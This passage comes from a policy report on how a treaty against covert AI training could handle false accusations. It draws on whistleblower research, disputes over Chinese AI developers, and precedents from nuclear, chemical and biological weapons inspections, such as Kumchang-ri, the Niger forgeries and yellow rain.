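s × G > x × F + c.

Suppose the reward is $1 million, a false report has a 5% chance of success, and AI has brought c close to zero. If the treaty body catches half of all liars, a $100,000 fine is enough to make lying unprofitable. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to be $1 million.

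An AI treaty body would do badly on several of these conditions. Its inspectors might be unable to tell a true report from a false one, and it could not fine a source protected by the rival government. For that government, G also includes the advantage it gains from the accusation, which could be worth far more than any reward. Abolishing rewards would therefore remove a motive for individuals but do little to stop planted allegations.

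Experience with company fraud is more reassuring. The economists behind the reward model wrote on the website VoxEU that false reports have not been a major problem in the United States, and the research network FREE Policy Briefs reports only a few anecdotal cases. Both rely on the same 2017 survey, which Spagnolo co-wrote, so they amount to one piece of evidence. A treaty body would also have less power, at least over a state that resisted, than an American regulator, which can demand a company's accounts and interview its staff under oath.

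### Why thirty successful tips can't show how common false ones are

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) contains the only dataset of whistleblowers that researchers have compiled specifically for AI policy. Beri and Baker randomly sampled the 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic papers.

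At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, and at least 87% seemed to have some moral motive. Their employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity.

All 30 tips in Beri and Baker's sample succeeded, which they name as its first limitation. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often accusations are false. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out debunked accusers, so they would look much the same whether one tip in a hundred were false or 99 were.

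For the same reason, a treaty body can't use the 30 cases as a profile of an honest source. Anonymity is a warning sign only if false accusers are anonymous more often than honest ones, and Beri and Baker's cases include no false accusers. They also think their figure for anonymity is too low for whistleblowers in general, since a case is more likely to become famous when the whistleblower is publicly identified. Half of the 30 first raised their concerns inside the organisation, so investigators could look for an internal complaint that predates the public accusation. Failing to find one would prove little, because the other half went straight to outsiders.

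Beri and Baker report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips. This ratio doesn't measure how many tips were lies, because a tip can be mistaken, too vague to use, or about something legal, and an award may be for a tip from an earlier year. Such an office still has a lot of sorting to do. One critic counts 30 to 50 staff in the SEC's programme, which would mean 500 to 830 tips a year for each person.

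Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If false tips often did, a company would have less reason to obey the rules, because it would expect to be penalized either way. A state would likewise have less reason to comply if it expected to be punished for a training run it had not carried out.

### Accusations against AI developers so far

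Several Chinese AI developers have faced accusations about how they trained their models. None of the accusations involved a treaty, and all remain unproven.

In July 2025, a research group called HonestAGI compared the weights Huawei had published for its Pangu Pro model with those of a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. It found a correlation of 0.927, while comparisons between similar models usually give no more than 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The group took this as a sign that Huawei had not trained the model independently. Huawei acknowledged drawing on open-source implementations and called this common practice.

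An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei then posted a long letter on GitHub, a website for sharing software. He accused a unit called the "Small Model Lab" of repeatedly taking competitors' weights, first Qwen's and later DeepSeek-V3's, and passing them off as Huawei's own. He wrote that colleagues had told him the unit deliberately trained on dirty data to remove Qwen's watermark. He also wrote that another team had struggled to train models of 135 billion and 718 billion weights from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

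Outsiders can repeat HonestAGI's calculation, because both companies published their weights. They may still disagree about whether 0.927 proves copying, since that depends on how alike two independently trained models can be. The letter is harder to check. Huawei employees could confirm its team names and model sizes, but outsiders have no staff list, and the writer had only heard the claim about dirty data from others. He was also accusing Huawei of doing less training than it claimed, whereas covert training means doing more than is disclosed. A state accused of covert training would have published no weights to compare.

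DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. A month later Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of those rules. He offered no documents. Nvidia described the computing behind DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the rules. The two figures can both be true, because DeepSeek gave the number of chips it used for one model and Wang was talking about all the chips it had.

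American companies have offered more evidence for another accusation, that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Toner reports that Anthropic attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. She thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do this, but says public information doesn't show how much it has helped them. Anthropic decided which interactions counted as distillation, and outsiders can't check its decisions without its records. The Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded.

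In 2026 the US government made a charge closer to covert training. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the best American models, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The article mentions no published evidence for the charge. The Chinese government has pushed back, and Moonshot has not responded.

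Kimi K3's abilities alone can't prove the charge against Moonshot. American lawmakers describe renting computing power abroad as a loophole in the export rules, and Congress is considering a bill to close it, so even proof that Moonshot used chips in Thailand would not settle whether it had broken the law. Under a treaty, the country that hosted the chips would also have to cooperate, because the accused government could not open the site to inspectors on its own.

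The White House official needed no forged documents to make this accusation, and Moonshot can't make the White House show its evidence the way a criminal defendant can make prosecutors show theirs. In 2026, for example, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and at a trial the prosecutors would have to show their evidence to his lawyers.

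## How were accusations against nuclear and chemical weapons states settled?

In the best-known disputes over nuclear and chemical weapons, accused states usually relied on evidence other than contamination, such as bare rock, old plant records or mistakes in a forgery. Contamination settled less than one would expect, given that work on these weapons leaves traces in its surroundings. Those traces should make it easier for a party to a nuclear or chemical treaty to clear itself than for a state accused of covert AI training.

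### What uranium and nerve agents leave behind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths 10 cm square, and each cloth picks up millions of dust particles. Laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a cloth, according to Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*. A grain of uranium oxide weighing a trillionth of a gram is about half a thousandth of a millimetre across. Factories can't avoid shedding such grains, because every process emits some material, however leak-tight it is, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In a report carried by The Fiji Times, Stephan Vogt, who heads the IAEA's sampling laboratory, compared this to cooking, which always leaves spatter around the kitchen.

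The procedure guards against false alarms. Inspectors work in pairs, one handling the used cloths and the other the equipment, and they wipe their own clothes first in case they have brought particles with them. The laboratory relabels the samples to hide where they came from, and analysts send them to at least two laboratories for detailed analysis. Particle analysis takes a few days and measures individual grains. Bulk analysis dissolves the whole cloth and takes three to four weeks.

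Uranium grains contain evidence of how they were made. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3–5%, and weapons typically need around 90%. If a plant's operators say it makes reactor fuel, they have to explain even a few grains at 90%. Particle analysis can also show the material's age and whether it has been in a reactor, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

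These traces outlast any political dispute, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Inspectors invented the method in Iraq in the 1990s, when bombing had wrecked a nuclear site and they couldn't collect ordinary samples. They wiped towels over the debris and picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA. The agency made the technique a regular inspection measure in 1996.

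A state that cleans up a site can still leave evidence behind. After Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in 2007, the Syrian government cleared the rubble and built over the site. IAEA inspectors still found uranium particles there in 2008. But Syria refused further visits, and the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Particle evidence can also be misleading. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA obtained similar parts from Pakistan, compared the particles, and reported in 2005 that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the contamination. Iran had hidden much else, but it was probably telling the truth on this point, and it needed Pakistan's help to show it.

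Nerve agents decay much faster than uranium, but their breakdown products can last for years. VX reacts with water to form ethyl methylphosphonic acid (EMPA), which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. Sarin also breaks down into methylphosphonic acid, by a different route. Ordinary soil contains almost none of these compounds, and laboratories can detect them at a few parts per billion (a few millionths of a gram per kilogram of soil). In 1992, human rights investigators collected soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked almost four years earlier. The British laboratory at Porton Down found breakdown products of sarin in the soil.

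Chlorine leaves less distinctive evidence because it is a common industrial chemical, used to treat water, and the gas disperses quickly. Accusing a state of using it as a weapon is somewhat like accusing a state of misusing a data center, since both have lawful uses and investigators have to rely mostly on witnesses, videos and documents.

### Kumchang-ri, an empty cavern

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 1998 the United States suspected it of building a secret reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, and the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working on the site.

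In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition politician, went further and claimed that the site would hold reactors and a reprocessing plant, and that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*, he cited the elite engineers, the electric wiring and the dam as proof. A reactor would need all of them, but so would many other large underground projects.

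North Korea first said that it stored food at the site and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. After months of talks it dropped the demand, and in March 1999 the two governments agreed on a visit. Fourteen Americans spent three days there in May. They crossed the tunnels repeatedly by a route they chose, and measured and filmed every underground area, according to the State Department report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found an unfinished complex, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

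The United States announced on 25 June that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework. Its experts judged the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, but said North Korea could convert them with substantial modifications. A second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

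In this case the evidence came mostly from what the visitors saw. When a journalist asked whether the team was holding any material from the site, the U.S. State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, declined to give details. Sceptics said that satellites had detected more vehicles and people before the visit, so North Korea might have moved equipment out. Rubin replied that construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect equipment there, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The unfinished tunnels were good evidence against the sceptics' suggestion. Had the tunnels been complete and empty, it would have been much harder to tell whether North Korea was innocent or had removed the equipment. An essay published by the Nautilus Institute in 1999 noted that North Korea would have wanted a report that the site was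 clean even if it had removed a nuclear facility.

Clearing the site took eight months from Kim's accusation. The United States gave North Korea 600,000 tons of food in 1999, and announced 400,000 of them the day before its team arrived. Washington insisted that the food was purely humanitarian. The Nuclear Threat Initiative values it at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had originally asked for. An accused state that can charge for access has some reason to delay clearing itself.

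The visit did change American conduct. Congress had threatened to stop paying for the Agreed Framework, and the findings helped the Clinton administration meet the conditions for $35 million in funding. Its envoy, William Perry, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the team left, to discuss better relations. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. In 2010 the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The inspectors had correctly cleared the mountain site of the charge against it, but that finding had no bearing on a different programme elsewhere.

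In 2001, after the Kumchang-ri tunnels had been cleared of suspicion, a South Korean magazine published the testimony of a North Korean officer, who said that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill some 30 km away. It is hard to see why anyone would build a mill that way, but finding the tunnels empty doesn't refute the story, because a ventilation outlet would also be empty. The testimony came from a translated Chinese report, and China had sent the officer back to North Korea, so nobody outside the country could question him.

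### Forged contracts from Niger

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush cited a British report that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. American officials also held papers that appeared to record Niger's sale of 500 tons of uranium to Iraq. A journalist had passed them to the US embassy in Rome the previous October. The IAEA, which was then inspecting Iraq, asked for the evidence behind the claim and received copies of the papers on 4 February.

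The forger had made errors that anyone with access to public records could find. A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and another referred to a constitution that Niger had replaced long before. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the United Nations Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

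Exposing the documents took about a month and required no access to Iraq, only that the accuser hand over evidence it had held for four months. A rival that invents an engineer and keeps him out of sight avoids the risk of being exposed this way.

ElBaradei also told the Council that his inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq and had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the US-led invasion began four days later. The public case for war also drew on the Iraqi exile known as Curveball, an insider whose false story governments believed.

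Exposing the forgeries also did not settle whether Iraq had sought uranium. Britain said it had separate intelligence, and an official British inquiry in 2004 judged the claim well founded. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had sought uranium after 1991. The White House withdrew the claim in July 2003, too late to affect the decision to invade. Refuting the documents quickly and completely had little effect because the accuser had other reasons for acting.

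### South Africa's uranium ledger

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to persuade the world that it had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. Swipe samples from its enrichment plant could not settle this, because they would contain traces of enriched uranium whether or not any of the product was missing.

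The IAEA approached this much as Scher and Thiergart propose to approach chips, by comparing what the plant could have made with what the government declared. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, and the uranium-235 has to end up in one or the other:

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If inspectors know these values for the feed and the waste, they can calculate how much uranium-235 went into the product.

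Small measurement errors matter a great deal. Suppose a plant has processed 300 tons of uranium, nearly all of which is now waste. If inspectors misjudge the waste's uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, their estimate of the uranium-235 in the product will be off by about 30 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb.

In 1992 South Africa's accounts of its nuclear material showed a gap, which could have meant that weapons material was missing. The government gave inspectors the enrichment plant's operating records, which went back to the 1970s, and let them visit sites beyond those it had declared. President F. W. de Klerk first admitted to the weapons in March 1993, when he said that his country was concealing nothing. By then his government had destroyed many technical documents on the weapons, but the plant's records survived. In September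 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

Settling South Africa's nuclear inventory took almost two years of unusually full cooperation. The IAEA did not give its broader assurance, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010, partly because South Africa did not bring the necessary inspection agreement into force until 2002. But other governments treated the country differently after 1993, and in 1995 it joined the group of states that control nuclear exports.

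South Africa had a strong motive to cooperate because its white minority government was giving up power and wanted to end the country's isolation. The decisive evidence was the state's own records, which nobody had expected inspectors to read. Without them, even an innocent government would have had a gap it couldn't explain.

### One soil sample from Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The United States said that the factory was making EMPTA, an ingredient of VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the American government's publicly stated physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the plant two months before the attack and analysed a month later. American officials gave few other details.

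The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own study from Thomas Tullius, who chaired Boston University's chemistry department. The samples came from 13 locations, including an undamaged septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA, in them, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which is hostile to American foreign policy.

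Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. Idris paid for his study, and its samples were taken after the missile strike. The American sample came from a single place and passed through an undisclosed chain of people, and no outside laboratory could retest it. Idris's evidence is stronger because it includes samples from the septic tank, and a factory that produced EMPTA would probably have washed some of it down the drains. But a negative result months later can't show what was in the soil the Americans sampled in June.

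If the United States had split its sample, as the IAEA does, and sent half to a laboratory that neither side controlled, an independent result could have confirmed or undermined the charge within weeks. Sudan asked the Security Council to send a fact-finding team, but the United States opposed this. In May 1999 the United States unfroze Idris's bank accounts instead of defending the freeze in court, but it never withdrew the accusation. Idris sued for the loss of his factory, and an American appeals court rejected the suit in 2010, ruling that judges could not review the decision to attack it.

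At the time of the strike, Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. It joined in 1999 (The National, 2026). The United States therefore had no right under the treaty to demand an inspection of Al-Shifa, and Sudan could not use the treaty's procedures to defend itself. The case shows that a physical trace can prolong a dispute when only the accuser holds it, but it is not evidence that the treaty's procedures fail.

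### What a false charge costs the accuser

Two arms control treaties are meant to deter false accusations while still letting states act on genuine suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has not taken effect because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The table compares Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention with Article IV of the Test-Ban Treaty.

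| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind a request | All appropriate information that gave rise to the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations or a state's own technical means, such as satellites |
| Who decides | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 members of the Executive Council must vote for it within 96 hours |
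| Warning to the accused | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | At least 24 hours |
| Secrets | The accused may protect information unrelated to the treaty | The same |
| Penalty for abuse | The Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost | The accuser may have to pay for the preparations, and may lose for a time its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council |

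The chemical weapons treaty's rules on challenge inspections favour the accuser. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member Executive Council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Members can block a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. They have twelve hours to decide, which is enough time to spot an absurd request but probably not a competent forgery.

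Once an inspection begins under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. It must therefore do much of the work of disproving the accusation, but in return it may protect unrelated secrets through managed access. For example, it may cover a machine or keep inspectors out of a room, but it should then offer another way to settle the question. The final report records how much access the inspectors had, so a state that shields too much will look guilty.

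The Test-Ban Treaty's rules favor the accused state. Its Executive Council would have 51 members, and an inspection request would fail if 22 of them abstained. The rule that a request must rest on technical data matters even more for insider allegations. An engineer's testimony about a secret explosion could lead a government to re-examine its seismic records, but could not justify an inspection on its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some negotiators also wanted to exclude data from national satellites and sensors, because they expected the best-equipped states to use it in a discriminatory way.

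A rule that excludes insiders' evidence is practical for nuclear explosions because they shake the ground, and stations around the world record the tremor. Some other traces fade quickly, such as xenon-133, a gas that loses half its radioactivity every five days, so the treaty requires inspectors to arrive within six days of a request. A treaty on AI training would have no equivalent of a seismometer, so excluding insiders would also exclude much of the evidence.

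Neither treaty strongly deters lying. Under the chemical convention, if the Council finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it need only examine whether the state should bear some of the cost. Being wrong is not abuse, and a government that knowingly passed on a forgery would say it had been deceived. The Test-Ban Treaty has stiffer penalties, but nobody has applied them. Inspectors have only carried out practice inspections, and governments have paid far less attention to the procedure for clarifying doubts, according to the Open Nuclear Network (2024).

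The penalties also apply only to formal requests, so a government that makes its accusation in a speech, a newspaper or a sanctions order risks none under either treaty. The United States made its accusations about Al-Shifa and Niger this way.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), calls the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state has ever requested one. The OPCW carries out the inspections but, as it told its members (OPCW, 2025), can't start an investigation itself. Three successive review conferences have discussed how to keep the OPCW ready for a request.

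In its first years as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018 the United States led missile strikes on Syrian facilities that it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked why, if the United States knew enough to choose the targets, it had not sent inspectors instead.

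Analysts have offered several explanations for why states don't use the inspection procedure. A request has to include the information behind the concern, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing because the accused state has moved its weapons, it can claim that the inspection cleared it. It may also retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser's own sites. And the longer the procedure goes unused, the more any request looks like a dramatic escalation. These risks would discourage honest accusers as well as dishonest ones, but dishonest accusers also risk having inspectors show that their claims are false.

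The accusation against Sudan is still in dispute. In 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in its civil war the year before, and imposed sanctions, adding more in July 2026. Sudan set up its own committee, whose interim report found no evidence at the sites it had examined. The American ambassador to the OPCW replied that a national inquiry was no substitute for independent verification and called on Sudan to give the organisation full access (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

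Sudan is now a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the United States could have requested a challenge inspection, which Sudan would have had to accept. Instead, several states used a milder procedure, a request for clarification, which gives the accused state ten days to reply. Sudan says that it invited American experts and that Washington never answered. Yet the Sudan Tribune (2026) reports that in June Sudan's envoy told the Security Council that an American team had already inspected four sites and taken samples, which is hard to reconcile with Sudan's other statement.

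In September 2026, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* described videos, messages and documents from what appeared to be a secret Sudanese programme to make chlorine bombs. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, told *The National* that the material was consistent with a chemical weapons programme but not enough to show that anyone had used the weapons. He said investigators would need to ask people who had been present what they felt, smelt and saw. Former OPCW officials have since interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and heard what they considered credible accounts of unexplained illness after military activity.

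None of this had reached the OPCW through official channels by late November. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said nobody had given her staff detailed information and urged members to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), from Sudan's state news agency SUNA, presented this as a lack of proof, but it shows only that the accusers have not submitted their evidence. Their failure to do so helps the government if the charge is true, and if the charge is false, Sudan has been under sanctions for over a year without a chance to answer the evidence against it.

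Sudan also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council that week, effective May 2027. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes this as a diplomatic setback, though Rwanda lost its seat in the same reshuffle.

An accused state can ask the Executive Council under Article IX to clarify a situation that has cast doubt on its own compliance. The Council can then help, but it can't compel the accuser to produce its evidence.

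### Clearing a building and clearing a country

Suppose outsiders think it 30% likely that a state enriched uranium at a named factory, and that swipe samples would detect this 95% of the time. If the samples show no trace of it, the probability falls to about 2%, and most governments would consider the matter closed.

Now suppose the accuser says only that the state has enriched uranium somewhere. Inspectors choose the most likely sites, with an even chance that these include the site where enrichment took place, if there is one. A clean result lowers the probability that the accusation is true only to about 18%, because the swipes, though as sensitive as before, can't detect dust in a building the inspectors didn't visit.

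Inspectors cannot feasibly sample every building. The IAEA took just over 470 environmental samples in 2021. At that rate, ten swipes from each of 1,000 industrial sites in a country would give the laboratories about 21 years of work. Inspectors could in principle sample air and water over large areas instead, but the IAEA's rules bar this until its board approves the method.

Syria shows the difference between eliminating the chemical weapons a country declares and establishing that it has no others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW thought it had eliminated by 2016. Investigators later established that Syria had gone on using chemical weapons, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive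 Council* reports that Syria's new government was helping the inspectors in August 2026. Syria and the OPCW were still destroying munitions left over from the old programme, including 42 that month, according to the same statement.

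## Are accusations about biological weapons a closer precedent?

Biological weapons are germs or toxins spread deliberately to harm people, animals or crops. Governments agreed to ban them in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors, and making germs leaves less evidence than enriching uranium. A state accused of breaking it would therefore find the charge hard to refute, much as a state accused of covert AI training would. If charges that are hard to refute attract liars, the history of biological weapons should contain many false accusations.

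### How a germ laboratory resembles a data center

Vaccine factories and germ weapons factories can use the same fermenters, filters and freeze-dryers, and even grow the same organism, since vaccine makers need dangerous germs too. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would still have to find out what it was for. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that the convention's first article doesn't mention research at all.

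A weapons maker also needs very little to start with. If one gram of bacteria doubled every hour and never ran short of nutrients, it would grow to about a ton in 20 hours. A real plant takes days, because workers have to move the culture through a series of larger tanks. A state could still destroy all but one vial of its stock before an inspection and start again afterwards. A state that hides a saved copy of a forbidden AI model has a similar advantage.

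Many germs die within days in sunlight or dry air, and lawful factories routinely sterilise their tanks with steam. Anthrax can survive much longer. Britain tested it on Gruinard Island in Scotland in 1942, and the island stayed closed until 1990. But anthrax also occurs naturally in soil, so finding it proves little unless a laboratory can match the strain.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Talks on adding one collapsed in 2001, and the convention's 187 members were still discussing how to strengthen it in July 2024 (CBW Events, 2024). A member with a complaint can call a consultative meeting under Article V or go to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but no standing body can investigate an alleged secret laboratory.

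A party accused of breaking an AI treaty would be better off in two respects than one accused of making biological weapons. A compute threshold is a number, so the two sides would at least agree on what counts as a violation. A large hidden cluster also needs thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, whereas germs grow in the wild.

### Insects in the snow

North Korea first accused the United States of germ warfare in May 1951, during the Korean War. The main campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea's foreign minister told the United Nations that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague and cholera. Two weeks later China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, claimed that 448 aircraft had taken part in such raids on north-east China in under a week. The charge was easy to believe because Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War and the United States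 had shielded the head of Japan's biological weapons programme from prosecution.

According to Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, China and North Korea refused investigations by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross and instead invited commissions organised by Soviet front groups. One of these, chaired by the British scientist Joseph Needham, published a 669-page report supporting the charge of American germ warfare, but its members had done no fieldwork and had accepted the evidence their hosts gave them. Dozens of captured American airmen also confessed to dropping germs, but recanted after their release. Their confessions are the closest this history comes to a planted allegation, since the accusers controlled the witnesses and what they said.

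In 1998 researchers obtained twelve Soviet documents through an intermediary. In one, dated 2 May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious" and promised to punish the Soviet staff who had helped fabricate the proof. Leitenberg, who has studied the case for decades, considers the documents conclusive. Some caution is still warranted because the Soviet security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, began the review during his power struggle with Nikita Khrushchev, and exposing a fraud by Khrushchev's protégés would have helped him.

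Some people still believe the accusation and question whether the documents are authentic. Thomas Powell, on OpEdNews, argues that nobody has properly authenticated them, and the essay *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* calls them forgeries. Leitenberg replies that three former Soviet officials have confirmed them. A Russian archive published the full text of one in 2010, but it is Mao's message telling Stalin about the alleged attacks and contains no admission of fraud.

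A memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, is better evidence that the charge was false. A Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death. Soldiers had found insects in the snow in January 1952, but his laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on them, and his staff found no suspicious illnesses. When he reported this, the Chinese commander called him an American agent. Wu wrote 45 years after the events, but his account agrees with the Soviet documents that there was no attack. The charge was very probably false, although North Korea and China still maintain it.

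### AIDS and yellow rain

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a well-known American scientist. The writer alleged that the US military had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, its biological research center in Maryland. A Soviet weekly took up the story in 1985, and newspapers in dozens of countries repeated it. Soviet officials backed away from it in 1987 under American pressure, and in 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence acknowledged the Soviet role.

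Scientists could refute this story without searching Fort Detrick. HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus and was found in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, before anyone could engineer a virus. An accusation of covert AI training is about a computation, and it is hard to think of similar evidence that could refute it.

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia, a charge known as "yellow rain" (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). The alleged victims were Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia. The evidence included refugees' accounts, a defector's testimony, and leaves with yellow spots. UN experts could not enter either country and reached no conclusion.

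Researchers then found that the spots were full of pollen and looked like the droppings of wild honeybees. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) says the Reagan administration kept repeating the charge in its reports on Soviet treaty violations, including the one for 1987. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) concludes that the evidence is consistent with no chemical or biological weapons having been used other than riot-control agents. Meselson helped develop the bee explanation, so he is defending his own work.

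Katz and Singer reviewed declassified records in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* and found strong support for the use of chemical or biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, though not enough for a definitive judgment. A summary from East Carolina University calls the Yellow Rain charge unproven and probably false, which seems right. But Haig's officials seem to have believed the charge, so the case is better evidence that mistakes can last for decades than that weak verification encourages people to make up accusations.

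### Cuba's insects and Ukraine's laboratories

Members of the convention have held two consultative meetings about accusations, the first at Cuba's request in 1997. Cuban officials had found *Thrips palmi*, a small crop-eating insect, in December 1996 and blamed an American anti-drug plane that had crossed the island on 21 October. The United States said the pilot had only released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner below him. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported a spokesman's statement that the plane carried no spraying equipment, and quoted an American entomologist who said the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean.

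The meeting lasted three days in August. The BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments considered matters unresolved, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. According to a broadcast archived by FAS, the chairman, Ian Soutar, said the meeting had not established a causal link between the flight and the insects. After further written comments, he reported in December that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because of "the passage of time".

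Cuba had asked for an investigation. The United States was probably innocent, but it opposed the investigation, which might have cleared it. The Trench notes that neither government asked for a genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from. Both sides then let the matter drop.

Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine owns and operates the laboratories, and American support for them grew out of efforts in the 1990s to dismantle the Soviet Union's weapons programmes, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. Russia's evidence included an American patent, the laboratories' germ collections, their funding, and a Turkish drone that could spray liquids.

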